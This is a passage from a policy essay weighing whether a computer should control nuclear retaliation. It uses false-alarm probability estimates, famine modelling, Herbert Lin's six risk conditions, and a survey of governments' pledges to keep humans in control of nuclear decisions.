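Published estimates of the danger vary widely. In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled the chance that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. Their average estimates were about 1% or 2% a year, with a plausible range from a small fraction of that to about 7%. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2008 that the yearly chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leading to full-scale nuclear war was between 0.02% and 0.5%. Both estimates are little more than careful guesses, because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war against which to check them.

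Suppose the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.1% a year, which is within Hellman's range for war, and that a launch computer would prevent a fifth of these attacks. Suppose too that nuclear wars kill about the same number of people however they start. The computer then passes only if it starts fewer wars than it prevents, which means launching by mistake less than once in 5,000 years. A country would have about 170 serious false alarms in that time, so the computer must recognise all but one of them, including those with causes nobody has thought of.

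That calculation favors the computer because it leaves out the people who would die if the computer retaliated when officers would have held back. It also treats the smaller alarms as harmless. At the rate Goldwater and Hart reported, there would be about 500,000 of these in 5,000 years, and the computer would have to classify every one as false.

Human leaders also make mistakes, and if Barrett and his colleagues are roughly right, human control is already dangerous. An AI might judge radar data better than a frightened president does. This is a fair argument for automation, and it could become stronger as AI improves. But a system that good should be more useful for preventing a launch than for starting one. Requiring both the leaders and the computer to believe an alarm would work like the two-vote rule in the alliance example. If each wrongly believed one serious false alarm in 20, and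 their mistakes were independent, only one in 400 would lead to a launch.

This would also miss a few more real attacks at first, but a government with submarines at sea could still retaliate half an hour later, once exploding bombs had confirmed that the warning was real.

Switching the computer on only in a crisis would improve its chances of passing. If it were on for 1% of the time, there would be a serious false alarm while it was on about once in 3,000 years, at the average rate. It might then pass even if it mistook half of these for real attacks, provided it prevented as many attacks as before. This is the best argument for the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin describe. However, mistakes are also more likely in a crisis. If false alarms were ten times as common then, there would be about 17 in 5,000 years while the computer was on, and it would again have to identify all but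 one as false.

### Famine in neutral countries

A mistaken launch might mostly kill people in countries that had no part in the war. Burning cities would put soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and reduce harvests for years. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the effects. A war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly, and more than 5 billion could starve within two years. A large war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion.

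These figures depend on how much would burn, how high the soot would rise and how well people would adapt. The study assumed that countries would stop trading food. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found in 2018 that a smaller exchange between India and Pakistan would put much less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had predicted. A 2025 review by the American National Academies emphasised how uncertain each step is. But even a famine a tenth as deadly as Xia's team estimated would kill more people than the explosions, and most of them would be bystanders.

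If a launch computer prevented more wars than it started, a farmer in Brazil would be safer from famine, and the hostage objection would have less force coming from him. The famine therefore doesn't automatically count against automation, but it is a strong reason not to make retaliation certain. Once one country had attacked, burning its cities in return would add soot to the sky and save nobody. An officer who held back might save more people in neutral countries than had lived in the country she was defending. This is the situation in Kavka's paradox, and a launch computer would resolve it by guaranteeing retaliation.

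The choice of targets therefore matters as much to neutral countries as the choice of trigger. A computer that could fire only at warships far from land would produce very little soot, but it might not deter a nuclear attack.

### Lin's six conditions

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, offers a way to judge military uses of AI without these probabilities. He thinks a use of AI with nuclear weapons is less risky the more of the following conditions it meets.

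1. Mistakes would have minor consequences.
2. Businesses are already developing something similar, so there is experience to learn from.
3. People have time to review the result.
4. Someone can check the result against a clear fact.
5. The rest of the system still works if the AI fails.
6. There is an independent way to limit the damage.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets nearly all of these conditions, while an automatic launch system meets almost none. The launch system might meet the last condition if its missiles could be disabled in flight, which Lin mentions as an improvement without recommending the rest of the system.

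Lin says that the conditions share no common scale, so policymakers should look at how many are present instead of adding them up. That seems a wise practical rule, since nobody has reliable numbers. But most of the conditions affect something already included in the net benefit test. Time to review and a fact to check against make mistakes less likely, and a way to disable the missiles makes mistakes less deadly. So the two approaches don't really conflict, and a system that meets none of the conditions is very unlikely to pass the test.

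Lin also warns against judging the computer apart from the weapons it controls. A government feels it must launch quickly if its missiles are in silos that an enemy could destroy. If it got rid of the silos and relied on submarines, a false alarm would be less dangerous whether a person or a computer received it. Conversely, if AI made submarines easy to find, every government that relied on them would have less time to decide, and automation would become more tempting.

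He thinks that no serious proposal would let a computer make the decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin would presumably agree, since in their design the president has decided in advance. But the president has decided only how to respond to a certain kind of attack. In automatic mode, the computer determines whether such an attack is happening, as Petrov had to do.

### What governments have promised

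Most of the main nuclear powers have said that people will stay in control, although their promises differ in strength.

The United States said in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that it would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress put a policy on AI in nuclear weapons systems into law in the defence act for 2025. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and communications but leaves final authorisation to people. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the unfinished 2027 act goes further. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would categorically prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow AI to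 help choose targets. The House version is less specific.

Britain promised in 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. That year, Britain, France and the United States also promised in a statement to keep humans involved in all actions critical to nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a shared statement rather than a treaty, and it included no way to verify compliance.

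Russia has made no comparable pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. It has promoted international rules on AI when they leave out the armed forces. A Russian resolution on AI that a UN committee adopted in November 2026 excluded military uses, according to the Kommersant newspaper report *Зампостпреда при ООН*. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces says that if an attack endangers its command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". Outsiders don't know whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so under a standing order.

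On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Russia, North Korea, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, although the last three had already promised human control. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The three Western governments may have objected because the resolution covers command and communications as a whole, while they had promised human control only over the most important decisions. They may also dislike letting other countries set rules for their weapons.

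A promise of human control may also mean less than it seems. Perimeter would have satisfied such a promise, because officers in a bunker made the final decision. A president who had chosen the responses and switched on automatic mode could also claim to have authorised the launch. Lin gives the example of a fully automated chain from the satellites to a confident recommendation to the president. The president is in control, but knows only what the computer has reported, and may well trust it too much.

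A stronger promise would also be hard to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not what its computers are for, and the state could show an inspector one program and later run another. Lin concludes that an agreement limiting military AI would be unverifiable. Schwartz and Horowitz accept this but still favour a binding ban on automated launch, written into each country's own law, because a government could hardly use an automated system to frighten an enemy without admitting that it had broken the ban.

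### When automation could pass

On present evidence, an American computer that launched nuclear weapons in response to warnings of an attack would fail the net benefit test. Submarines and delegated authority already make retaliation likely, so automation could add little to deterrence. For that small gain, the United States would be relying on the computer to recognise almost every false alarm for thousands of years, and nobody could show beforehand that it would.

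A smaller nuclear state could make a better case for automated retaliation. Suppose it has fifty missiles and no submarines, and a much stronger neighbour might kill its leaders in a surprise attack. A computer could raise the chance of retaliation from almost nothing to near certainty, which might prevent a large share of such attacks. The system would have to respond only after independent sensors had confirmed several nuclear explosions on the state's territory and attempts to contact every surviving leader had failed. It would be on only in a crisis, and the neighbour would know about it. If the missiles were aimed at isolated military bases, the system might save more people than it endangered.

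The government would still have to explain why it didn't put officers in a bunker at the end of the chain, as the Soviets apparently did. The officers would need only a few minutes to ask whether the explosions made sense. A dictator might answer that he doesn't trust his officers to launch, or fears that they would launch without him. The first reason can support automation if the officers' doubts would encourage an enemy to attack. But the officers might also hesitate because launching would be wrong.
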